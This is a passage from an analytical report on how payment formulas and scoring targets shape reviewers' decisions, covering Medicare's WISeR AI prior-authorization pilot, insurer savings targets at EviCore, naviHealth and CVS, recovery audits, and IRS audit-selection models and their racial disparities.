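Audits are the safeguard closest to random re-review, because they can find wrongful denials that nobody contests. Under CMS's 2025 plan, auditors would compare vendors' decisions with the coverage rules, and a high rate of improper decisions would lower a vendor's quality score. But the score has little effect on a vendor's pay. Suppose a vendor makes 1,000 denials that stand, 400 of them wrongful, and the audit puts it in the worst band. It earns $436,500. If it had made only the 600 correct denials and scored full marks, it would have earned $291,000, so the wrongful denials add $145,500 to its income even after the penalty. The participant guide provides for taking back payments after successful appeals but has no similar provision for wrongful denials that an audit finds.

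CMS has stronger powers outside the formula. It can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove a vendor from the pilot. The threat of losing several years of income could easily outweigh the 11 percent calculation if the vendor believes CMS will carry it out. Removal is probably less likely because CMS has one vendor in each state and would have to find a replacement. EFF's list of the documents it has obtained so far includes a guide to how the audits work but no audit results. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data in June 2026.

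The last safeguard exempts doctors with a good record from review. To qualify, a doctor needs at least ten requests in an assessment period and an approval rate of at least 90 percent, though vendors may set a lower threshold. The exemption lasts at least a year, with no more than ten checks of the doctor's records annually. The first exemptions were due to start in July 2026.

The vendor earns nothing from an exempt doctor's requests, and its own decisions determine which doctors qualify. A doctor with ten requests gets the exemption after one denial but not after two, so a second denial can earn the vendor money directly and also keep the doctor's future requests under review. If the vendor denies ten of every hundred requests and all ten denials stand, it earns $4,850, or $48.50 per request reviewed. It loses money by exempting the doctor if an average review costs less than that, and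 is better off granting the exemption if a review costs more. AI makes reviews cheaper, so exemptions are more likely to lose the vendor money.

### The plan to ask doctors and patients

CMS originally intended to score vendors on more than savings, accuracy and speed. One of the three parts of its 2025 plan covered the quality of the review process, including audits and response times. Another was a survey asking doctors, suppliers and patients how easy it was to submit a request, how quickly the answer came and whether the vendor explained it clearly. Some of the survey's results would count towards the quality score and so affect the vendor's pay.

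For the third part, health, CMS proposed to watch for signs that patients still had the problem the refused service would have treated, such as more surgery or painkiller prescriptions. It might also track emergency visits, unplanned hospital stays and deaths. The plan was less clear about whether these results would affect vendors' pay. CMS said it could not measure outcomes separately for every service, partly because some services had no suitable measures.

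In its 2026 payment note, CMS describes the quality adjustment as a reflection of accuracy and timeliness. CMS says it may add other measures later, but doesn't mention the survey or patients' health. The adjustment therefore makes only a small correction to the savings score, for errors and delays that CMS can check fairly quickly. Rewarding speed does little to protect patients from wrongful denials, because a vendor can refuse a valid request within three days and still get the full score for timeliness.

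Restoring the survey and the health measures would not fix this if the multiplier stayed the same. Under the current bands, the quality score can carry a penalty of at most 10 percent, no matter what CMS adds to it.

### What happened to the use of care

The first study of the pilot's effects appeared in *JAMA* in October 2026. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota, Michael Barnett of Brown University and their colleagues used Epic Cosmos, a collection of electronic health records covering more than 300 million patients. They compared monthly use of the targeted services by Original Medicare patients in the six pilot states with use in the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it. They assumed that, without WISeR, use in the pilot states would have followed the trend elsewhere.

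University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain, the most common service in the pilot, fell by 15 percent relative to that trend. The other targeted services together fell by nearly 20 percent, according to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Use did not fall for services that CMS had planned to include but left out, which makes it unlikely that some unrelated change in the six states caused the drop.

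The gaps narrowed over time. For the injections, the reduction shrank from about 21 percent in the first quarter to about 9 percent in the second, while for the other services it shrank only from 21 to 18 percent. The researchers suggest that vendors and doctors may have been adjusting to a new process, or that doctors were learning what they needed to send.

This is good evidence that the pilot reduced treatment, but the researchers could not tell whether patients needed the care they didn't get. The 15 percent could be wasted injections that Medicare was right to stop paying for, or injections that patients in pain should have had. The figure also combines refusals with delays and with requests that doctors never made, although the vendor is paid only for refusals.

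The study also cannot show that the payment formula caused the fall, because all six states use the same formula. Prior authorization has reduced spending in Original Medicare without that formula. CMS reports that spending on a group of outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, dropped from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023, and says that prior authorization contributed. Medicare's ordinary contractors handled those requests. If CMS had paid some WISeR vendors for their costs and others by results, comparing them could have separated the effect of the payment formula from the effect of prior authorization.

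### Denials and delays in the first months

EFF's lawsuit has produced the most detailed record of how the pilot began. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) published about 1,000 pages in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reports that another 800 followed in October. EFF opposes the way the pilot works, but the documents come from CMS and its contractors.

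Two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix Health, the vendor in Washington state, denied more than it approved, according to EFF. At the example's $485 per denial, the vendors would earn $9.7 million if 20,000 denials stood. The real amount could be very different, since prices vary and doctors will have gotten some denials reversed by resubmitting.

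Figures from Texas look less extreme. AASM, the American sleep medicine academy, describes a Washington Post analysis, cited in EFF's complaint, which found that 62 percent of Texas requests were approved at first and 84 percent after human review, compared with 92 percent in Medicare Advantage nationally. By those figures, human reviewers approved more than half of the requests that had not passed the first stage. The final refusal rate was still twice the Medicare Advantage rate, but that comparison isn't quite fair to the vendor because CMS chose services it already suspected were wasteful.

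Delays affected a larger group of patients, including those whose requests were eventually approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In feedback about Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited for procedures. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reported in June that doctors and patients were calling the trial "horrendous". *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026), published in Newsweek, cited an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, which found that approval alone could take four to eight weeks, although patients used to have the whole procedure within about two.

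CMS noticed many of these problems early. Between January and March, it wrote to four of the six vendors, and Hanson describes the letters. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It accepted full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. It replied that it had joined about a month after the others, that the faults were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews, and that it was meeting its deadlines by February 28.

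CMS told Virtix that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete letters, and that its denials showed "patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the programme's guidance. Innovaccer's online portal was due to open on January 5 and was still not working after an extension to February 5. CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payment. The released records contain no written reply from either company. By September, CMS had also required a corrective plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit on decisions, according to the law firm Parker Poe's client note, *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

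### Bad pay or a bad launch

The launch probably caused most of the delays. A vendor earns nothing from an unanswered request, and slow answers lower its quality score, so the formula gives it no direct reason to delay. CMS started the pilot six months after announcing it. About a month before the start, Innovaccer warned that its software lacked some functions and that there had been no time to test the full process with doctors. It said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, as EFF reports. A company that cared only about the formula would not have volunteered this, because approvals pay nothing. In April, CMS postponed two planned services, deep brain stimulation and a spinal procedure, to allow more preparation time, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

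The formula may still have made the delays worse. A vendor pays for its own staff and systems but earns money only from denials. Spending more to speed up approval of valid requests brings in no extra income, so the vendor has a reason to keep that part of its operation small. The quality multiplier can reduce its pay by at most 10 percent.

The high denial rates are harder to explain. The payment formula should lead to high denial rates, but so should a rushed launch, because doctors who don't yet know what to send will have more requests refused for missing information. If the launch was to blame, denials should fall as doctors learn the rules, but if the payments matter more, denials should stay high, especially for expensive services and for doctors who seldom resubmit.

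In the *JAMA* results, the use of injections recovered quickly, which looks like a launch problem or a learning process. The other services, some of which use implants that cost far more than an injection, hardly recovered. That would fit an incentive to deny expensive care, but it could also be because doctors who request a treatment only a few times a year take longer to learn the rules. Denial rates by service and quarter, together with the results of CMS's audits, would distinguish these explanations much better than total use does.

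### The pilot's position in Congress

In May 2026, GAO decided that the notice creating WISeR counts as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. CMS's parent department had not sent the notice to Congress and argued that it was only guidance. GAO disagreed because the pilot gives doctors new requirements and could change the decisions on their claims. The decision covered only rulemaking procedure, not whether the payment formula is fair or vendors' denials are correct.

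The finding helped opponents seek a repeal vote, but in July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to end the pilot. Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, reported that the vote followed party lines. The parties are less clearly divided in the House of Representatives, where the Republican-led Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill in June that would have banned federal money for WISeR. The bill stalled, according to Hanson, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, so opponents could try to put the ban into its replacement before Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

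## Savings targets in private insurers and recovery audits

Medicare pays its WISeR vendors for each denial, but a payer can push reviewers towards savings without paying per denial. The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer gains when a member's care costs less. Its managers can pass that pressure on to reviewers through a software setting, a staff performance goal or a savings target in next year's budget.

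Insurers can save large sums on care after a hospital stay. In 2023, average payments in traditional Medicare were $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility (which provides short-term nursing and therapy), $24,000 for a rehabilitation hospital and $43,000 for a long-term acute care hospital, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. A month of home health visits cost about $1,900 in 2022, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

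### EviCore's threshold

EviCore, the review company that refused Little John Cupp's heart procedure, promises insurers that they will spend $3 less on care and other costs for every dollar they pay the company.

Suppose an insurer pays EviCore $1 million a year, each refusal saves $1,000, and nothing else saves money. EviCore then needs 3,000 refusals to save the $3 million it promised. If its reviewers refuse 15 percent of requests, they have to see 20,000. If doctors learn the rules and the reviewers refuse only 10 percent, EviCore has to send them 30,000 requests, even though there is less waste to find.

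Former employees told ProPublica that when EviCore wasn't saving enough to prove its value, it adjusted its review threshold to send more requests to human reviewers, sometimes without the insurer's knowledge. One former employee said that Aetna and Cigna had asked for "high touch" plans, which send more requests to review. Aetna replied that it never automates denials on medical grounds, and Cigna didn't answer questions about such plans.

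EviCore also moved the threshold the other way when doctors or employers complained about refusals. Those complaints might at least point to real mistakes, whereas a shortage of savings is no evidence that reviewers have been approving the wrong patients.

Cigna said that EviCore's reviewers are separate from the teams working on algorithms and contracts, and that they apply the same guidelines for every client. This separation could protect a reviewer's judgment of a single request, but the threshold takes effect before any reviewer sees the request. A former employee disputed the claim about guidelines, saying that executives asked for closer attention to them when a particular client wasn't seeing savings.

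In Arkansas, EviCore has refused almost 20 percent of requests in full or in part since 2021, compared with about 7 percent in Medicare Advantage in 2022. The comparison is unfair to EviCore because insurers hire it to review specialised and expensive procedures. Nobody has published how many of the extra refusals were wrongful.

Regulators have done little about the threshold for manual review. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that changing the number of manual reviews didn't appear to break any standard, though paying a reviewer to reduce claims troubled him. Connecticut fined EviCore $16,000 after finding more than 77 violations in 196 files.

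### naviHealth's one percent target

naviHealth manages care after hospital stays for several Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth bought it in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of six million earlier patients, then predicts how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home. It produced the 16.6-day estimate for Frances Walter.

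Ross and Herman obtained internal documents showing that naviHealth made that prediction a target for its case managers. In 2022, the total days used by a case manager's patients were supposed to be within 3 percent of the predicted total. In 2023, naviHealth cut the margin to less than 1 percent. If the algorithm predicts a total of 100 days for ten patients, they can use no more than 101. If one of them needs ten extra days, the other nine together have to use at least nine fewer days than predicted.

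Such a narrow margin is very hard to meet through accurate prediction alone. Suppose a case manager has 27 patients with a predicted stay of 17 days each, and actual stays vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of eight days. The predicted total is 459 days and the target allows about 463, but chance alone gives the actual total a standard deviation of about 42 days. Even if the predictions are right on average and every patient leaves at the right time, the case manager will miss the target nearly half the time, so the only reliable way to meet it is to end some stays early.

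The 2023 goal also counted short stays, including those that ended because the patient went back to hospital. If a patient predicted to stay 15 days returns to hospital after three, the case manager gains 12 days to use on other patients. The return would count as a probable failure in a score based on patients' health.

naviHealth's case managers run the algorithm, collect the records and recommend either more care or a denial to one of the company's doctors, who decides. Former case managers said that they could lose their jobs for missing the length-of-stay target, and that the doctors refused most requests for extra days anyway. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her partly for missing her target and partly for late paperwork.

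An appeal adds days to a stay, so it also counts against the target. Lynch said her supervisor told her that her patients appealed too often. Another former case manager said she had orders to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that naviHealth could start another review. Gloria Bent won two appeals for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, and lost the third a few days later. He was back in hospital the day after he came home.

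UnitedHealth said that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or reward staff for doing so, and that medical directors make the decisions under Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the target was one of several measures and didn't apply to individual patients. The spokesperson also said that repeat denials can follow a real change, such as a newly installed wheelchair ramp. The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the account of how managers enforced it comes from three former employees.

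Even if the predictions were accurate, the target could still be unfair. Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out that people also leave nursing homes because they can't afford to stay. The algorithm treats those departures as normal recoveries. If naviHealth adds the stays it has cut short to its database, its later predictions will be shorter too.

### What insurers' documents showed the Senate

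The Senate subcommittee's 2024 report on the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers includes CVS figures that can be used to estimate how much software's approvals and denials would each add to a savings score. In October 2022, CVS estimated that approving up to 174,000 hospital and nursing facility admissions automatically would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. It put the savings from its 225,000 denials of such requests at $2.5 billion, or about $11,100 each.

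Let q be the chance that a human reviewer would refuse a request. Automatic approval saves $76 in review costs and gives up an expected $11,100 × q in denials. It therefore pays only when

q < 76 / 11,100 ≈ 0.7%

Given these averages, an insurer that cared only about savings would send a request to a person even if it had a 99 percent chance of approval.

CVS tested two settings of a model for approving admissions, using nearly half a million past Medicare Advantage requests.

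| Setting | Approvals that CVS counted as mistakes | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize savings | 1.5% | gain of about $3.6 million |
| Maximize auto-approvals | 2.1% | loss of more than $400,000 |

CVS's own staff decided which approvals were mistakes, so the test didn't measure whether the staff's denials were right. Under the savings setting, the mistake rate was 5.2 percent for post-hospital care and 0.5 percent for acute hospital care. A later presentation suggested automatically approving only 2 percent of requests for post-hospital care. CVS didn't start using the model until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities. It told the subcommittee that it had kept trying to approve more requests automatically.

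In April 2021, managers asked a CVS team to find $19.5 million in Medicare savings for the following year and gave it about a week. The largest item on the team's list was Post-Acute Analytics, which used AI to monitor patients in nursing facilities and reduce spending on their stays. By November, CVS expected the program to save $77.3 million over three years. CVS ended it in 2023. CVS also shelved a plan to require permission for fewer services because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

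UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7 percent in 2019 to 22.7 percent in 2022, while its overall denial rate barely changed. During early tests of a model that sorted requests into automatic approval and human review, reviewers worked faster and denied more requests. According to the company's minutes, reviewers were finding evidence against approval that they had previously missed. If that is true, some of the extra denials corrected wrongful approvals, but the subcommittee's denial counts and company documents aren't enough to confirm it without the patients' medical records.

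The rise also coincided with naviHealth taking over this work, but that doesn't prove nH Predict caused it. UnitedHealthcare says the algorithm doesn't decide admissions.

More recent figures suggest a problem with naviHealth's review process, whatever part the algorithm plays in it. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, found that naviHealth denied 14 percent of requests for skilled nursing facilities, compared with 11 percent for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. The insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. These rates aren't adjusted for differences between patients.

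Humana's refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the high cost of such care. The rise is weaker evidence against Humana than it first appears, because the company had relaxed its rules during the pandemic and the 2022 rate was only 7 percent above the 2019 rate.

In July 2026, two senators on the subcommittee wrote to UnitedHealthcare that little seemed to have changed. The company's refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities was 12.6 percent in 2022 and 12.9 percent in June 2024 (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). The senators asked which AI tools it uses and how it keeps them from unduly influencing clinicians.

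### The lawsuits in 2026

The main case over nH Predict began in November 2023, when the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth on behalf of a proposed class of members. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them. The remaining claims rest on UnitedHealth's contract with its members, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that software took over those decisions, and it might not be enough to show that a savings target influenced the doctors.

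The case could still produce the best evidence so far about such targets. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict's goals, the savings the company expected on care after hospital stays, and the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend denials. UnitedHealth doesn't have to produce the algorithm's source code or data.

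InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company got an extra month because some records were almost nine years old. In May, the court gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* shows that in August the parties were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions, and the court left that question for later in its March order.

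A promise that doctors will decide claims may not protect patients much, even if a court enforces it. ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cupp's daughter sued UnitedHealthcare and EviCore, but her lawyer later dropped both companies from the case. Lawsuits against employer-funded plans like Cupp's go to federal court, where an insurer that loses pays for the treatment but owes no punitive damages. In the worked example, this corresponds to a penalty F close to zero. The insurer risks little more than the price of the catheter procedure, plus its legal costs.

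### The case for counting savings

Someone has to track spending, because doctors and nursing homes also respond to how they are paid. Ross and Herman acknowledge that for decades nursing homes profited by keeping patients as long as they could, and that some billed Medicare for care patients didn't need or never got. The Senate report cites studies in which Medicare Advantage patients used less care after leaving hospital than other patients and did as well or better, although most of that research used data from 2018 or earlier.

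The best evidence that a savings programme can cut waste comes from Medicare's recovery auditors. These private companies check claims that Medicare has already paid, including those for hospital admissions that may have been unnecessary. They earn a percentage of the money they recover and must return this fee if the hospital wins on appeal.

At an illustrative fee of 10 percent, an auditor who recovers $10,000 for an admission earns $1,000. If hospitals overturn half of such findings, the auditor still earns $500 on average for each, and so gains from any doubtful challenge that costs less than $500 to make. WISeR has the same weakness, but recovery auditors review care the patient has already received, so a mistaken finding costs the hospital money without delaying that patient's treatment.

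Shi (2024), in *Monitoring for Waste*, studied how the audits affected hospitals and patients. Shi compared hospitals near the borders between auditors' regions, because some auditors were much more aggressive than others. Shi also compared patients who reached the emergency department just before and just after midnight, using a 2013 rule that exempted most stays crossing two midnights from audit. The later arrivals had to stay longer to qualify for the exemption, so admitting them carried a greater risk of an audit.

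Each dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved the government $24 to $29. The savings came mostly from hospitals admitting fewer patients, rather than from money the auditors took back. Shi found no evidence that the affected patients' health suffered. Hospitals spent money on compliance, mostly at the start, including on software for judging whether a patient needed admission. The $24 to $29 figure doesn't subtract that cost.

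Most of the savings came from deterring unnecessary admissions, which earned the auditors nothing. Their fee depended on recovering payments, and they had fewer to recover when a hospital stopped making these admissions. A payer that judged the auditors by recoveries alone would miss most of what the programme achieved.

The lack of measured harm may not carry over to naviHealth's decisions. Hospitals could often still treat a patient in the same building without formally admitting them. A nursing home patient who can't yet climb stairs may have no comparable care at home.

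Research on drugs shows that refusing care in advance saves money, but what patients did instead is less reassuring. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot-Goldberg, Burn and colleagues, 2023) studied low-income people whom Medicare had randomly assigned to drug plans. The plans required prior authorization for different drugs, so the researchers could compare similar people with and without a restriction.

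A restriction reduced use of the drug by 26.8 percent. About half of the people who would otherwise have taken it switched to a related drug, and the other half took nothing. The restrictions saved $96 in drug spending per person per year and created about $10 in paperwork costs. On these figures, the policy is worthwhile if patients lose less than the remaining $86 a year in health benefits on average. The loss is close to zero for someone who switches to an equally good drug, but it could be far more than $86 for someone who stops taking a drug they need.

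### Waste or friction

A payer's accounts record the same saving whether a patient didn't need a service or a doctor gave up asking for it. In an extreme example, plaintiffs suing Carelon, EviCore's largest competitor, alleged that the company set its fax machines to accept only five to ten pages, then denied longer requests because documents were missing. Carelon denied the allegation and settled for $13 million in 2022. If the allegation was true, the savings had nothing to do with medical need, and the denials probably fell most often on the sickest patients because they had the longest files.

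Savings are more likely to come from cutting waste when patients get a cheaper treatment that works as well, as some did in the drug study, and from friction when the outcome depends on whether patients persist. In the inspector general's sample of skilled nursing requests, patients appealed 18 percent of refusals and insurers reversed 95 percent of those. Out of every 100 refusals, insurers reversed about 17 and patients left 82 uncontested. If the uncontested cases were as strong as the appealed ones, friction produced nearly all of the savings. But they may have been weaker, since people with good cases have more reason to appeal.

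An insurer could test whether its reviewers cut waste by using the kind of threshold EviCore already uses. It could take requests with a 75 to 95 percent chance of approval, send a random half to reviewers, approve the rest automatically, and follow both groups for a year. If the reviewed group cost less, counting doctors' time on paperwork and any care that replaced refused services, and its patients were no sicker, the reviewers would have been cutting waste.

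## Tax audit selection: what is predicted decides who is audited

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, chooses most of its audits on suspicion, but it also audited about 14,000 people a year at random between 2010 and 2014. Researchers have used the results of the random audits to work out whom the agency would audit if it scored returns on different bases. They used real tax returns, unlike the worked example, which uses invented claims.

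The choice matters because the agency audits only about one individual return in 200. According to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS, Americans underpaid their 2021 taxes by an estimated $688 billion. About $542 billion of that came from people and companies reporting too little on their returns.

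### The discriminant score and the random audits behind it

Since 1969, the IRS has ranked individual returns by a discriminant score. The underlying method, linear discriminant analysis, starts with returns that auditors have already checked and finds the weighted sum of entries that best separates the returns with errors from those without. In simplified form,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where each x is an entry on the return, such as claimed expenses, and each w is its weight. The IRS works down the list from the highest score and marks the entries worth questioning. It keeps the details secret so that people can't adjust their returns to avoid an audit.

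The score depends on the National Research Program, in which examiners check a random sample of returns almost line by line. These research audits made up about 2 percent of all audits for tax year 2014. They largely solve the selective labels problem, because the IRS gets audit results even for people it had no reason to suspect. But examiners miss some tax evasion by people with high incomes, so a model trained on the results will tend to underestimate what those people owe.

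The score also covers only part of the agency's work. The IRS used it to select about 29 percent of the field audits that its small business division closed in fiscal year 2023. Roughly 70 percent of all audits happen by mail, and MITRE (2020), a research organisation that works with the IRS, explained that the score doesn't apply to them. The score comes from full audits of the whole population, while a mail audit checks a few entries for a narrow group.

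*Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019), a report by the IRS's inspector general, TIGTA, recommended using the results of ordinary audits to improve the score. The IRS replied that the results in the report contained nothing it could act on. Ordinary audits can show that a particular suspicion is rarely confirmed, but not what the agency missed on returns it didn't audit.

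### Three targets and two taxpayers

The IRS's main measure of audit selection is the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without any change to the tax owed. A high rate means examiners are wasting time and bothering honest people. The rate can look too high for recent years because audits that find nothing tend to close sooner. The agency could also judge its audit selections by the dollars it recovers per audit or per hour of staff time.

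These targets can lead an agency to audit different people. Suppose a waiter has a 95 percent chance of owing another $1,000 because of a wrongly claimed credit, and a business owner has a 60 percent chance of owing another $30,000. An agency that wants a low no-change rate audits the waiter. One that wants the most money per audit audits the business owner, because that audit should bring in $18,000 on average, compared with $950 for the waiter.

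Accounting for staff time can reverse the order again. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, the IRS can close an average audit of someone claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-paid workers, in five hours. If the business owner's audit takes 100 hours, it yields $180 an hour, while the waiter's five-hour audit yields $190 an hour.

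### Predicting whether tax is missing, or how much

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) tested these targets on 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They trained models on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest, weighting the results to represent the whole country. Each model ranked taxpayers, and the researchers simulated auditing the top 0.644 percent, about 1.1 million people a year.

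Some models predicted whether a person had underpaid by more than $200, and others predicted the amount. The researchers used linear discriminant analysis as a stand-in for the IRS's confidential formula. They also used random forests and gradient boosting, which are more flexible and combine many decision trees. The last two columns of the table are the researchers' revenue totals divided by the number of audits and by the cost of the audits.

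| Prediction and method | No-change rate | Revenue per audit | Revenue per dollar of audit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether tax is missing, linear discriminant | 12.8% | $5,400 | $29 |
| Whether tax is missing, random forest | 3.5% | $2,700 | $38 |
| Whether tax is missing, gradient boosting | 4.2% | $3,600 | $51 |
| Amount missing, random forest | 23.3% | $9,100 | $20 |
| Amount missing, gradient boosting | 20.0% | $9,100 | $20 |

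The random forest that predicted whether people had underpaid tax had the lowest no-change rate but also raised the least money. It selected nobody in the top fifth of incomes and almost none of the people that a selector with perfect knowledge would have chosen. Underpayment is more common among high earners but harder to predict. Ranking people by the predicted probability that they underpaid therefore favors small, obvious errors by people with lower incomes.

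Predicting the amount underpaid moved audits towards people with high incomes and more than tripled the random forest's revenue, but it also led to audits of more people who owed nothing. Applying standard fairness rules to the original model, which was still predicting the wrong thing, worked much less well. When the researchers required it to catch underpayers at the same rate at every income level, its revenue fell from $3.05 billion to $0.69 billion, and it still audited too few of the highest earners.

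Revenue per dollar of cost can also mislead, because an agency judged by it would turn down extra revenue that far exceeds the extra cost. Gradient boosting that predicts whether tax is missing has the highest ratio in the last column. Switching from it to the random forest that predicts amounts would cost another $420 million and bring in another $6.2 billion, or about $15 for each extra dollar.

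An agency with a fixed budget has a better reason to consider cost. The audits selected by the models that predicted amounts required about $500 million, while the researchers estimate that the IRS had spent an average of about $125 million a year. With $125 million, auditing the largest predicted amounts first raised $2.2 billion. Ranking people by predicted amount per dollar of audit cost raised $21.1 billion, but nearly all the audits fell on people with low incomes, because auditing someone in the top tenth by income can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits.

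The $21.1 billion is probably too high. It combines the missing tax found in thorough research audits with the costs of ordinary ones, and a cheap mail audit won't find everything that a line-by-line check does. Audits of poorer people are cheap partly because the IRS chooses to do most of them by mail and to count a failure to reply as an admission that the person owes the money.

In 2014, the IRS audited the lowest earners more often than any other group except people earning nearly $1 million. The low cost of mail audits is a more likely explanation than the discriminant score, because audit rates under the researchers' version of the score mostly rose with income. However, the researchers couldn't examine the agency's full selection process.

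### A racial gap without race as an input

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does this even though it doesn't ask taxpayers their race and selects audits of earned income tax credit (EITC) claims largely by software.

The researchers used about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly from tax year 2014, and estimated each person's probable race from their name and neighbourhood. Because these estimates can bias the result, they calculated a range for the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers, and checked their assumptions against a subset of people who had reported their race elsewhere. The audit rate was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher for Black taxpayers than for others, while the overall rate was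 0.54 percent.

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more often than most taxpayers, but this explains only part of the gap in audit rates. Among EITC claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. The gap also remained when Elzayn and colleagues compared people who had underpaid by similar amounts.

To find the cause, the researchers used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate different ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit. The IRS has said publicly that its main programme for these audits looks for overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. The simulation audited Black claimants more often than others when it targeted overclaimed refundable credits, but less often when it targeted all underpaid tax.

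Suppose a self-employed man hides so much income that he appears poor enough for the EITC. He underpays by $10,000, including $3,000 in credit he shouldn't have received. A woman claims $4,000 in credits for a nephew who doesn't meet the rules. A model that predicts overclaimed credits ranks her first, while one that predicts all missing tax ranks him first. In the data, the EITC claimants who underpaid most were disproportionately non-Black people with hidden business income, while Black claimants were more likely to break the rules on claiming children.

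The IRS has a case for focusing audits on tax credits. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that the share of EITC payments that were improper rose from 24 percent in 2020 to 32 percent in 2022, and these claims are cheap to audit. In the simulations, targeting all underpaid tax led to more work on business income and raised the cost per audit, but the same number of audits found more missing tax. The choice therefore depends partly on the agency's budget.

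The choice of target doesn't fully explain the racial gap, which was larger than differences in overclaiming would justify even when the simulated audits targeted only overclaimed credits. The researchers suspect that the available data, such as records related to child custody, predict errors less well for some groups than for others. Their results suggest that the IRS could change its model to narrow the gap and still find nearly as many overclaimed credits.

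### Money that arrives after the audit

A score based on the tax an audit recovers leaves out what the taxpayer does the next year. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) measured both in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, using the IRS's internal accounts and audit records for tax years 2010 to 2014. They found that $1 spent on audits initially raised $2.17 on average, and about $3.20 when the person audited was between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income.

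They then used random audits to measure the effect on later payments. Because chance determined who was audited, they could attribute later differences in tax paid to the audit. The extra tax paid later came to at least three times what the original audit had raised, so a score that counts only immediate recovery misses at least three quarters of the money. If an audit brings in $3.20 per dollar at first and three times as much later, the full return is $12.80.

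Boning and colleagues found that an audit's effect on later payments was fairly similar across incomes. Leaving it out wouldn't greatly change which income groups look most worth auditing, but it would make fewer audits look worthwhile, so an agency that scores itself on immediate recovery will do too few. For example, an audit that costs $1,000 and recovers $400 appears to lose money, but it gains $600 if it also brings in $1,200 in later payments.

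The full return was more than $12 per dollar spent for taxpayers above the 90th percentile of income and $5 for those below the median. This seems to contradict the finding that a target based on cost would send nearly all audits to people with low incomes, but the two studies measured different things. Boning and colleagues looked at audits the IRS actually carried out and took their costs from detailed accounts. Black and colleagues used a model to pick the most promising tax returns and counted only examiners' hours and pay, leaving out overheads, time spent on appeals and any later revenue. The study of actual audits is probably the better guide to whether the IRS should spend more on auditing high earners.

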